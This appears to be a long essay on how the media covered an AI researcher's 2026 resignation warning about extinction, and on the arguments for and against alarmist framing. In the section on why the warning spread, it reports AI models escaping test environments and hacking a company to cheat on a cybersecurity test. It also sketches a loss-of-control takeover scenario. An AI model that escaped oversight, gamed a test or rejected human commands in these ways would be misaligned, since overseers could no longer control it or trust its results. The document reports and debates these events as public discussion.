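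Coxon qualified his warning more in interviews than in his posts. He told Cooper that current AI is not a threat to civilisation, but that he was frightened by how fast it was improving. TMZ, a celebrity news site, opened its report with this qualification. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he drew the same distinction for Wired and said that colleagues called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity". He also told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. This was much milder than his statement in the first post that "neither company is acting responsibly".

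Coxon told TIME that losing control of AI was "the default trajectory in the next couple of years" unless people acted. He left because he had concluded that progress was speeding up and nobody had it under control, not because of any single breakthrough. He regretted his part in that progress, and described colleagues who shared his worries but had accepted the race as inevitable and tried to do their work as safely as they could. At a minimum, he wanted the leading companies to agree not to speed up recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.

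A viewer who saw only one interview could have concluded either that there was no danger yet or that there was almost no time left. Coxon believed something close to both, which is hard to convey in a headline. CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill* (2026) promoted his remark that AI development "doesn't look that different from say, 'Terminator'". The comparison is familiar, but it suggests killer robots, whereas he was worried about software that improves itself.

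ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) introduced Coxon as a former safety researcher. He had actually worked on making models more capable, which is why TIME considered his departure unusual. Unlike a safety researcher, who might quit over safety after losing an argument at work, Coxon was objecting to the work he had done himself.

### How it would happen, and who disagreed

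PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) covered the subject well in only seven minutes. Its guest on 9 September was Amrith Ramkumar, the Wall Street Journal reporter who had interviewed Coxon the day before. The presenter, Geoff Bennett, said that nobody was describing a chatbot out to kill everyone, and asked what chain of events people did have in mind. Ramkumar explained that models might train themselves, learn to reject human commands, gain control of drones or robots, and then decide that they didn't need humans to reach their objectives. He added that the people giving these warnings weren't necessarily calling the outcome likely. However, Bennett seemed to attribute Hubinger's 10% figure to Coxon.

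In *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns* (Huo, 2026), broadcast on NPR the same day, Sacha Pfeiffer asked how such a scenario could come about. Huo, the reporter, played a clip of Daniel Kokotajlo saying that nobody could recover from a loss of control once AIs ran enough data centres, factories and weapons. Huo then went through the steps and added, "we're not there yet". The segment did not include a sceptic, and Pfeiffer closed it by disclosing that Anthropic gives NPR money.

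Both reporters said too little about why an AI system would kill people. Not needing people isn't a reason to kill them, and Huo's phrase that humans would be "in the way" doesn't specify what they would obstruct. Both reporters left out that people could switch the system off or might want the same resources. Still, PBS and NPR explained much more than the Associated Press did. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026), the AP report, covers the resignation and the summer's security incidents but doesn't explain how either could lead to extinction.

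The sceptics who did appear mostly questioned motives. Bennett raised the suspicion that AI companies warn of AI's dangers to shape the rules for their industry, and Ramkumar attributed that suspicion to David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. Ramkumar answered that Coxon had resigned and so had no obvious interest in such rules. TIME quoted the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who called the posts "sanctimonious doomer posting", and Coxon pointed in reply to the chief executives' public statements about extinction. Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026) reported doubts about motives from the White House and from critics in the technology world.

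The question of motive was fair. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that Nolan put at close to $2 trillion, and talk of godlike machines can make a product sound valuable. But a company can have a selfish reason to say something true. People who heard Sacks's objection and Ramkumar's answer learned about Coxon's finances, but not about whether a superintelligence would obey people.

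### Politicians and Anthropic's chief executive

By 11 September, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) had quoted a House Democrat who wanted Congress to "act with urgency". Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning "out-of-control" model development. Lichtenberg, who collected these reactions, also counts Sanders's plan for a pause as one, but Sanders seems to have been working on it already. On 15 September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

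The reaction crossed party lines, but neither party was united. Trump dismissed the dangers of AI as a "hoax". Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) reports that more than a dozen Republican lawmakers disagreed with him, telling the broadcaster MS NOW that they take the risks seriously. Five days later the same site published *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), in which other Republicans dismiss the warnings as a money grab. Ramkumar said on the first day that even those who wanted regulation agreed on little about what it should contain.

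Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI answered reporters' first requests for comment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," according to paddo, who adds that Amodei then published a plan to keep building. That description is a little unfair, because Amodei also called for a slowdown that month. But he and Coxon disagreed about what to do in the meantime. Amodei thinks a careful company should stay at the front of AI development while it argues for rules, whereas Coxon had decided that no private company could do this safely.

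### What the view count measures

Bennett put the count at more than 70 million on the evening of 9 September, and Axios put it above 115 million later that day. By 13 September paddo put it at 169 million, so about two thirds of the five-day total came in roughly the first day. Leike's post had drawn 6.1 million. Sharma's had drawn about 1 million after 48 hours, less than a hundredth of Coxon's count after about one day.

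These figures count views, so someone who scrolls past the posts twice adds two. Huamani nevertheless wrote that the posts "reached more than 100 million people overnight", and Lichtenberg at one point describes the views as 100 million accounts. Reports also differ on whether the total is for the first post or the whole thread. The total includes views by people who didn't read the posts and people who thought Coxon was a crank. It leaves out everyone who heard about him on television or from a friend, so it may understate how many people knew of the warning. The comparison with Leike and Sharma is still informative because X counted views for all three in roughly the same way, and the gap is far too wide for imprecise counting to explain.

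### Why this warning spread

Coxon told Wired that it was "basically a question of timing", and pointed to the models that had recently escaped from their test environments. OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced that summer that models had done this and got into real computer systems. In the best-known case, OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Huo reported that transcripts show the models understood that people didn't want them to do this. Leike and Sharma had no comparable incidents to cite. The incidents also prolonged the coverage of Coxon. His second week of interviews included PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns what may lie* (2026), which followed OpenAI's disclosure of six more cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour.

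Lichtenberg puts more weight on anger about data centres. Polls showed opinion turning against them in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey said that building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. Lichtenberg thinks people who already resented the industry were more willing to believe the worst about it. This probably explains the reaction of politicians better than the reaction on X. A senator whose voters hate the local data centre has good reason to be seen worrying about AI, but electricity prices don't give people a reason to share a post about extinction.

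Support from colleagues also set the case apart. Ramkumar said that others at Anthropic could easily have distanced themselves from Coxon, but that one of its top scientists instead agreed with him and added a number. This gave reporters a second story by the next morning and made it much harder to dismiss Coxon as one disgruntled employee who was exaggerating.

The staff letter of July 2026 helps test all three explanations because it came after the first escapes and the turn against data centres, and its signers were current employees.

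| | Leike, May 2024 | Sharma, February 2026 | Staff letter, July 2026 | Coxon, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escaped models in the news | No | No | Yes | Yes, with more cases |
| Majority against data centres | No | Just forming | Yes | Yes |
| Public support from serving staff | None noted by Lichtenberg | None noted by Lichtenberg | Over 1,100 signers | Hubinger, Marks and Benton |
| Main message | Safety had lost out to "shiny products" | "The world is in peril" | Government should back tools for slowing AI | AI's builders think it could kill everyone this decade |

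The letter had every advantage in the first three rows and still drew far less attention than Coxon did. The obvious difference is the wording. Sharma's farewell was so unspecific that Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation, Listened* called it "extreme vagueposting", and the letter was a request for a policy. Coxon said in one plain sentence who might die and when. Plain wording can't be enough by itself either, since the 2023 statement on extinction was also plainly worded, as was Hinton's warning when he left Google. Perhaps a warning draws this much attention only when it is blunt and the public has recently seen something go wrong, but with so few cases, nobody can rule out luck.

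The last explanation depends more on luck. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the term "availability cascade" for a self-reinforcing process in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, and those who find it plausible repeat it. Some people treat everyone else's apparent belief as evidence, while others go along in public to avoid the consequences of disagreeing. Suppose a senator with no opinion about AI hears ten colleagues call it an emergency. Their agreement is strong evidence if each of them has studied the question separately, but it amounts to only one opinion if nine are repeating the first. The senator usually cannot tell which is the case.

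A trivial event, like an early share by the right account, can start such a cascade, which would explain why similar warnings were received so differently. But view counts can't show that a cascade took place, because they don't measure belief. A researcher would need to know what people thought before they saw the post, and whether they changed their minds because of the argument or because of other people's reactions. Hubinger, Marks and Benton work on the problem and had their own reasons, so they weren't simply copying Coxon. But they also work at the same company and talk to the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers would be.

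A cascade spreads claims by repetition, so it can spread a true claim as easily as a false one. Lichtenberg concludes that Coxon's enormous reach doesn't make his claim any more credible than Sharma's or Hinton's. His reach doesn't make the claim less credible either, and showing that the September alarm was a cascade doesn't show that it was mistaken. Dismissals can spread in the same way. A Republican who calls the warnings a money grab may have looked into Anthropic's finances or may be repeating a phrase heard from colleagues.

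## The case for warning the public about extinction

Several advocacy groups had spent years trying to put a warning like Coxon's in front of that many people. The best known is Yudkowsky's nonprofit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It did mostly technical research until about 2022 and then turned to "raising an alarm", in the words of a fundraising appeal by MIRI (2025). Another is ControlAI, which lobbies politicians in Britain, Canada and the United States. Their case for warning the public goes roughly like this:

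1. Many of the people who build AI think there is a serious chance that it will kill everyone.
2. People whose lives are at risk are entitled to know.
3. Governments could prevent the catastrophe, but they act when voters care.
4. The warning should therefore be plain, and nearly everyone should hear it.

### From experts' fears to a public campaign

Some of AI's builders have said publicly what they believe about the risk, so the public doesn't have to rely on campaigners' accounts. Hubinger had put his own figure above 10%. Two days after Coxon's posts, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Paul Christiano, another well-known researcher, who helped develop a training method behind ChatGPT. Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

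Nate Soares, MIRI's president, advises people whose concerns are dismissed to ask what the other person knows that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies don't. This is a good answer to someone who calls the worry a fringe belief, but it doesn't show that experts agree. ControlAI's leaders, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, acknowledge this in a footnote to their funding plan, *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*. They write that some worried experts have ideas for building superintelligence safely, and that the one thing most of them accept is that it can't kill anyone if nobody builds it.

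Of the arguments for warning the public, the argument that people are entitled to know about the risk depends least on whether publicity works. A patient should be told about a serious risk of an operation even if the news only frightens them. MIRI makes this argument in a campaign from late 2026, *Do not accept*, which imitates the terms and conditions that people click through without reading. One term is "You accept that our AIs are already escaping our control", and the reply under it is "You don't have to accept this".

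According to *rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026), MIRI's chief executive says that "the public never agreed to the risks". rcc, a user of the forum LessWrong, was glad that MIRI was running a campaign but thought its film would convince few newcomers. The film says that superintelligence threatens everything people love but doesn't explain why, and neither the film nor the website defines the word. Some viewers might confuse it with "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Another user thought the film was fine because plenty of people already distrust AI companies. That distrust may make the film effective, but a campaign about consent should inform people as well as make them more suspicious. The comparison with surgery suggests that it should also tell them that other experts think the risk is tiny, since a patient would want to know if other surgeons thought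 so.

The political part of the argument is that elected officials respond to voters. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI named policymakers and their staff as its main audience, but said it also had to reach the public because elected officials "want to please their constituents". Miotti and colleagues add that the pressure must seem to come from many places. A ban on superintelligence would require a country to give up economic and military advantages, and a government can easily ignore a small faction that asks for this.

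One critic of this plan, in the comments on *USD50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, objected that the main obstacle is conflicting interests, not missing information. ControlAI expects little conflict because, as it rightly says, almost nobody wants to die. But a minister who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand can understand the whole argument and still prefer the economic growth. Ministers also hear far more from the other side. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, written with a co-author, lgonza counts at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters in British records for the last quarter of 2024 and all of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

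The campaigners want the warning to be widely heard because they think most people have never come across it. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, agrees. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, he points out that a fifth of Americans had never heard of ChatGPT, and that even people who think they know the case for AI risk have probably heard only a few stray sentences of it.

Miotti and colleagues expect the average person to need seven to ten exposures to a message to remember it, a rule from marketing that has some research behind it. They calculate that with $50 million a year they could show their advertisements about thirty times to a tenth of American adults. They also believe that repetition keeps helping after dozens of views, but admit that no research supports this.

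MIRI envisions a slower process in which someone hears about the danger on a talk show or social media, looks it up, finds a book or website that explains it properly, and then follows MIRI for regular reminders. MIRI calls the lasting material "rock" and the news-driven material "wave". It decided to start with the rock, so Yudkowsky and Soares wrote a short book with a long online supplement.

The claim that the public has a right to know is a moral one, so no poll could refute it. Most of the rest of the case depends on how audiences behave. The campaigners predict that people will believe the warning once they hear it, that this belief will turn into pressure on politicians, and that a blunt warning will achieve this better than a mild one. All of these predictions could be false even if the danger is real.

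### Is persuasion the easy part?

ControlAI is most confident that people will believe its warning. Gabriel Alfour, who advises ControlAI and co-wrote the funding plan, divides the work into four steps in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*: getting people's attention, informing them, persuading them and getting them to act. He says ControlAI skips the persuading because people already care about staying alive. In his view, organisations that worry about seeming respectable are mostly avoiding an uncomfortable conversation. Experts had warned ControlAI that politicians would not be receptive to talk of extinction or superintelligence, and had recommended discussing "current issues" instead.

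His evidence is a list of signatures. By May 2026, 125 members of Britain's national and devolved parliaments had signed ControlAI's statement, sixteen months after about three members of staff began contacting them cold. After a briefing, about half of the politicians who weren't already supporters signed. lgonza compared the campaign with eight others and found it among the fastest. Zero Hour, a small climate campaign that relies on pressure from constituents instead of briefings, took five and a half years to win over 246 parliamentarians, about half ControlAI's rate. Both authors belong to a group that works with ControlAI and let its staff comment on the draft. They disclose this, but it is a reason to check the comparison.

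Only about 46 of ControlAI's 125 signers were members of the House of Commons, whereas the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, won the support of 87 MPs in a year. The People's Pledge also had a sympathetic press and most of the public on its side from the start. A commenter on Alfour's essay, who had earlier counted 35 MPs among ControlAI's signers, noted that 33 MPs had signed a separate motion on AI that February. The commenter then looked up five of ControlAI's signers at random and found only one who had spoken publicly about superintelligence. Alfour replied that the campaign had also led to two debates in the House of Lords.

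The statement's wording matters more than the number of signatures. It says that Nobel laureates and company heads want the risk of extinction to be a global priority, praises specialised AI, and warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, but not for a ban. The experts who expected politicians to avoid the word "extinction" were wrong, at least in Britain. But the campaigners who insist most on plain speech collected these signatures for a text much milder than their own message, so the signatures can't show that plain speech would win support for a ban.

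### Blunt or careful

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI's Yudkowsky and Soares write that "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", and they add that they aren't exaggerating for effect. MIRI gives three reasons in its strategy for speaking this bluntly. Many other groups already offer a watered-down message, including some whose staff privately agree with MIRI. Audiences are tired of political manoeuvring and can tell when someone is manipulating them. And a mild warning would never justify a request as drastic as a worldwide shutdown. MIRI accepts that some people will stop inviting it to events as a result.

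Soares also thinks people respond better to bluntness. He describes a dinner where people worried about AI tried to sound reasonable to an elected official. One did so by suggesting that future systems might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried that self-improving AI could wipe everyone out, and that this might start within three years.

In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page of the book's online supplement, Soares adds that people notice when a speaker's stated reasons aren't the real ones, and that there may not be time to introduce the subject gradually.

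Allies disagree most clearly about SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Soares describes it as more or less a requirement for annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters, some of them friends, to be much more explicit about extinction. After the veto, one of them concluded that Soares had been dead wrong, since an even milder bill might have passed. Soares drew the opposite lesson in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He argued that politicians had understandably treated the bill as red tape for an ordinary industry, because it required only paperwork in response to a threat to everyone's life. He admits that the episode fits both views.

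He thinks the response to the book is better evidence. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave qualified praise and one had no time. That is an impressive rate, but the qualified praise came from a retired general who doubted that AI was on course to cause extinction, so an endorsement doesn't always mean agreement with the book's title. Most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment. The friend who had helped draft SB 1047 was surprised by the praise, but pointed out that bluntness might not have worked in 2023 even though it worked in 2025.

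Dario Amodei is the most prominent defender of caution. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he blamed some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 for talking about AI risk in a "quasi-religious" way and demanding extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thinks this made a backlash inevitable and turned AI risk into a partisan issue on which nothing gets done. He also calls the belief that doom is inevitable self-fulfilling, presumably because people who hold it stop trying. Early in his own 20,000-word warning, he writes that "nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood". He recommended limited rules for now, with stronger ones if clearer evidence of danger appeared.

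The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objected that "doomerism" is a slur and that Amodei was blaming the backlash on the people trying to prevent a disaster. Amodei gives little evidence for his account of the backlash. Washington's enthusiasm for AI also followed a change of president and heavy investment, and might have come about whatever tone the warnings took. He also has an obvious interest, since the shutdown MIRI wants would close his company's main business. He could still be right about tone. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* agreed with Soares that speakers shouldn't seem ashamed of their beliefs, but thought it a mistake to present a belief as obvious to people who don't find it obvious.

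Blunt speakers can be careful about facts. In *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, a member of MIRI's communications staff wrote that the group had published little in six months partly because of its strict standards, and that "Respectability may be overrated, but credibility is not." The groups also sometimes vary their style. ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), alongside teachers' and actors' unions and several religious organisations. Its stated aim is to keep humans in charge of AI, which people can support without having an opinion about extinction.

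Another worry is that frightened people might turn to violence. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* observes that most people can do nothing to change the course of AI development. It warns that a radicalised young man who expects everyone to die might see burning down a chief executive's house as "the lesser of two evils". In *Are you saying we should panic?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that violence would poison the debate and make the international cooperation they want harder to achieve. Their reasoning is sound, but it can only dissuade people who read it.

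MIRI has a harder time answering the fear that publicity draws people into the AI race, because it already has. In February 2023 Sam Altman said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in general AI and played an important part in the decision to start OpenAI. Mowshowitz's *Book Review* reports that Yudkowsky and Soares admit their earlier efforts often went badly by their own standards, and it jokes about companies proudly announcing that they will build what MIRI warned against.

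Campaigners reply that the problem is governments' partial understanding. An interviewee in CryptoSlate's *‘People deserve to know this threat is coming’* says that governments know enough about superintelligence to want to race towards it but not enough to see the danger. Vice President Vance doesn't fit this explanation well. He had read *AI 2027*, which explains the danger at length, but when Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Some of Soares's friends took this as a bad sign, but Soares was encouraged that Vance was at least discussing the real problem.

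### A warning without a remedy

Two days after Coxon's posts, Forlini, a journalist who covers AI, got a message from a friend, an arts reporter, asking about "the impending AI apocalypse and what to do about it". She had no answer and thought Coxon should have given one. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complains that he named no project to shut down, no law to pass and no leader who should resign, and that he produced no documents showing what the companies had done wrong. She expected his warning to cause more anxiety than change. She quotes Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who said that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" on either company because he revealed nothing secret.

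Krietzberg is right, but Coxon was objecting to something the companies do openly, so there may have been no secret to reveal. He also suggested remedies, such as a temporary ban on improving models. Forlini's complaint is stronger if it is about ordinary people, because Coxon appealed mainly to other AI researchers, who can refuse to start a training run when ordinary people can't. Forlini still saw some value in the posts. She thought that by speaking without proof, Coxon might have made it easier for colleagues to speak up.

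The advocacy groups do propose remedies. MIRI published a draft treaty alongside the book and later developed it into a draft international agreement. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) reports an op-ed in The Hill that called on the US government to lead a global halt. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* says the group has drafted bills for Britain and the United States. Amodei offers remedies too, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought them a better reason to read the essay than its warnings.

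ControlAI also puts its remedy next to the warning. Its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, has the heading "Top experts say AI poses an extinction risk on par with nuclear war". Below that, ControlAI says that prohibiting superintelligence can prevent this, and invites visitors to take action. The heading goes further than the 2023 statement, which didn't say that the two risks were equally large. More than 30,000 people have used ControlAI's tools to send over 200,000 messages to politicians. About 2% of its subscribers act when it emails them such a request.

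This gives the arts reporter something to do, but she might reasonably ask whether it would work. Miotti and colleagues put their chance of winning an international ban at about 10% with $50 million a year and about 30% with $500 million, and say these figures are mostly gut feeling. Someone who heard both the warning and these odds might feel almost as helpless as someone who heard only the warning.

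In its 2024 strategy, MIRI ruled out organising protests, which it didn't consider one of its strengths. But by 2026 it was collecting pledges for a march on Washington, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 443*. The pledges take effect only when 100,000 people have signed, so nobody who signs is committing to a small protest.

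## The case that extinction coverage misleads the public

Many journalists and academics think the public has heard far too much about the risk of extinction from AI, while ControlAI thinks too few people have heard the warning. The coverage of Coxon gave these critics a new example, though some of their objections contradict each other. Critics of the AI companies say that extinction talk hides the harm AI does now and makes the companies' products look powerful. Others say that reporters present members of one intellectual movement as neutral experts. A third group, mostly people friendlier to the technology, says that the predictions are guesswork and the alarm holds back useful inventions.

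### Harm that is already happening

*Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) makes a careful version of the first complaint. It appeared six days after Coxon's posts, when the heads of several AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Lennard declined to guess whether the executives believed what they said, but wrote that warnings about extinction are "highly convenient" either way for anyone who would rather not deal with the damage AI is known to do now. She also found the timing suspicious, because opposition to data centres was spreading across party lines and schools were banning AI from classrooms.

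Talk of extinction might suit executives because a future superintelligence has no victims yet, so nobody can sue over it. *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (Bode, 2026) links to a lawsuit over a current system, which claims that an AI with a 90% error rate had forced elderly people out of rehabilitation. That case has a defendant and a figure that a court can check. Bode argues that doom talk helps companies overstate what their software can do and prepares the ground for laws that protect them from competitors. Bode also argues that it separates executives from the results of their own decisions and takes attention away from the collapse of American regulation.

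Critics have argued that extinction coverage misleads the public since at least the 2023 statement on extinction. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Vice in *AI CEOs Say AI Poses Risk of Extinction* that the statement looked like "a media stunt". She thought it made the technology seem more powerful than it was and drew attention away from harms such as the spread of bias and the pollution of public information. In *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*, Bender and Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, asked for research and policy to concentrate on "not using this technology to hurt people". In May 2026, on their podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Hanna complained that an event on existential risk held by Bernie Sanders had mentioned data centres and other actual harms only in asides.

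*Attention on existential risk from AI*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects several versions of the complaint from June 2023. In one, Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, calls the extinction argument a "ghost story" that hijacks attention. The reply points out that people who disagree about the size of a risk will also disagree about what counts as a distraction from it. A reporter who spends the week on electricity bills is distracted if Hubinger's 10% is right, but Lennard is right to prefer that coverage if the true figure is close to zero.

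The complaint also assumes that people have a limited amount of concern, so that worrying more about extinction means worrying less about everything else. A later section describes experiments that can test this, but the November 2026 midterm elections offer a hint that it may be wrong. Jarvis (2026), in *A glossary for AI cultists vs. us*, is scathing about doom talk, but agrees with Politico that "safety hawks, populists, and child-safety advocates" joined forces in those elections against AI companies and their data centres. People worried about extinction were voting the same way as people worried about their children or their water supply. That isn't what we would expect if talk of extinction had distracted voters from other harms, although one election can't show what they would have cared about if nobody had mentioned extinction.

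### Are the warnings marketing?

Many critics go further than Lennard and say the warnings are a way of selling AI. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who say their product could wipe out humanity are saying their work is supremely important and deserves enormous investment. Mark O'Connell thinks apocalyptic ideas feed the hype and help the industry raise capital, as he writes in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (2026). Tenbarge calls the warnings a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic" in *I don't believe AI will kill us all* (2026).

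Another version of the argument concerns regulation rather than investors. In 2023 The Nation, crediting the columnist Brian Merchant, described existential threats as a marketing strategy. It asked why, if AI was so dangerous, Sam Altman had threatened to pull OpenAI out of the European Union over planned regulation there. Altman was meanwhile proposing a system under which only companies rich enough to invest in safety could develop AI. This is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it.

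The conservative site The Daily Wire made the same accusation in September 2026, calling Coxon's resignation "an op". It argued that Anthropic had apparently fallen behind OpenAI's newest model and so wanted government to shut out its competitors, especially makers of open-source models. Its main evidence was that officers of three advocacy groups had shared Coxon's post within fifteen minutes. Jaan Tallinn, a creator of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic, had given money to all three groups or their affiliates on the advice of the same fund.

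This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Coxon obviously planned his announcement, but people plan all kinds of announcements. Tallinn is also one of the largest donors to groups that worry about extinction, so any three of them that reacted quickly might well have shared him as a donor. These groups also lobby for restrictions that would apply to Anthropic too.

Lennard mentions that AI shares fell in the days after the executives spoke, which is an odd result if the warnings were an advertisement. A few days of trading are weak evidence of a company's value over ten years, and strict rules might still help the largest firms by ruining the small ones. But the advertising theory depends on the loss being temporary, and nobody could have known that it would be.

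The theory also doesn't easily explain warnings from people who have no product to sell. Hinton had left Google before he gave his. Yudkowsky and Soares, whose estimates of doom Arc reports as 99.5% and "above 95 percent", want a ban that would leave the companies with no new models to advertise. Their alarming claims do bring them readers and donations, which is a reason for some suspicion, but not for thinking that they are promoting an industry they want to close.

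The history doesn't fit the claim by Ball (2026), in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, that extinction is "a story imposed by the AI industry itself" either. Yudkowsky co-founded his institute in 2000, fifteen years before OpenAI existed, and Bostrom's book also came out before the company was founded. The companies got the story from people like Yudkowsky and Bostrom. They may well have found it useful later, which is a smaller claim and much easier to defend.

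In Echo Live's *'The fearmongering around AI is irresponsible', says professor* (2023), Barry O'Sullivan, a professor who has worked on AI since the 1990s, suggested a test of sincerity. He said that if the people building AI really believed it threatened everyone, surely they would try to turn it off. Samuel Marks of Anthropic has given two reasons why they don't: commercial incentives, and a belief that less responsible developers would carry on without them. That belief is convenient but not incoherent, and plenty of people who accept climate science work for airlines. Coxon passed O'Sullivan's test by leaving, but critics still accused him of marketing.

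He had expected to be accused of marketing. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote in posts quoted by The Washington Times (2026), adding that many executives soften their language in public to sound sensible. His denial is weak evidence by itself, because a person running a marketing stunt would also deny it. His colleagues' replies are better evidence of sincerity, because a company preparing to sell shares gains nothing obvious from a senior researcher saying it has no plan for making superintelligence safe.

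Proof that someone warns of extinction out of self-interest wouldn't settle whether the warning is true. A locksmith who warns of burglaries profits from fear, but anyone can check the warning against the number of burglaries. No such number exists for superintelligence, which is probably why people keep arguing about motives. *AI hype and panic are two sides of the same coin*, published by New Lines Magazine in 2023, argued that Elon Musk and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, were polishing their image as futurist gurus with talk of an AI apocalypse, but allowed that "they might actually believe it, too".

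When viewers have nothing else to judge by, as in a short television interview, they are right to trust a guest less if the guest stands to make money. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, says that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators, not more. This is a fair reason to discount an executive's unsupported assertion, but not an argument that anyone can examine. The same caution would apply to critics. Émile Torres, one of the best-known critics of the extinction debate, was seeking money in October 2026 to expand a new institute to oppose the people behind that debate, and has a book on them due in 2028, according to *Humor and Dread* (Torres, 2026).

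### The movement behind the experts

In *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026), the philosopher Torres says the AI companies began as an attempt to bring about a utopia, and that profit became important only after ChatGPT. Torres therefore doesn't think the extinction warnings are mainly marketing. Torres says journalists keep interviewing people who share this utopian worldview, such as Bostrom, Kokotajlo and Soares, without telling audiences what it is. Torres belonged to the movement from 2009 to 2019, wrote much of its academic literature and was once friends with Kokotajlo.

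Torres and Gebru coined the name TESCREAL for this worldview in 2023. The letters stand for seven overlapping schools of thought:

- Transhumanism: people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology.
- Extropianism: an early and very optimistic branch of transhumanism, dating from the late 1980s.
- Singularitarianism: machine intelligence will soon transform the world, and people should help this go well.
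- Cosmism, in its modern form: humans should spread through space and merge with their machines.
- Rationalism: here, the community around the forum LessWrong, which tries to improve how people reason.
- Effective altruism: people should use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible.
- Longtermism: improving the distant future is among the most important things anyone can do.

Torres says these schools all hope that humans will create or become a new species, fill the universe with trillions of digital people and live in something like paradise. Torres quotes Musk calling humanity the "biological bootloader" for superintelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to a bigger one.

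Torres's best point is about the phrase "existential risk", which most viewers surely take to mean that everyone might die. Bostrom introduced the term in 2002 and defined it as an outcome that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". On that definition, a comfortable world that never develops much further could count as a catastrophe, but the replacement of humans by machines descended from our own might not. Torres therefore thinks that even a superintelligence with the goals its makers intended would probably end the human species. A host who asks only whether the AI will obey its makers does not find out what they would want it to do.

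An editor could not satisfy both Bode and Torres, because Bode thinks the story of AI killing everyone is a fiction that suits the industry, while Torres thinks the industry may really cause extinction and that reporters have described only half of the danger.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, wants similar disclosure for different reasons. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she asks reporters to find out who is behind any warning about out-of-control AI, what ideas shaped it and who pays for the work. She says most of the warnings come from the rationalist and effective altruism movements, and that their biggest funders are Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. But she separates the doomsayers from the optimists who build AI, while Torres puts both in the same movement.

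People given the TESCREAL label mostly find it absurd. The effective altruist who wrote *Against TESCREALISM* says he doesn't know what about half of the acronym's seven words mean, and that most effective altruists he knows don't either. Gebru, speaking at Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, called the movements' link to eugenics "direct" and said it had surprised her. He rejects the claim that the movements descend from eugenics, arguing that effective altruism comes from the philosophers Peter Singer, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, none of them eugenicists, and that a movement doesn't inherit every opinion held by people who influenced people who influenced it.

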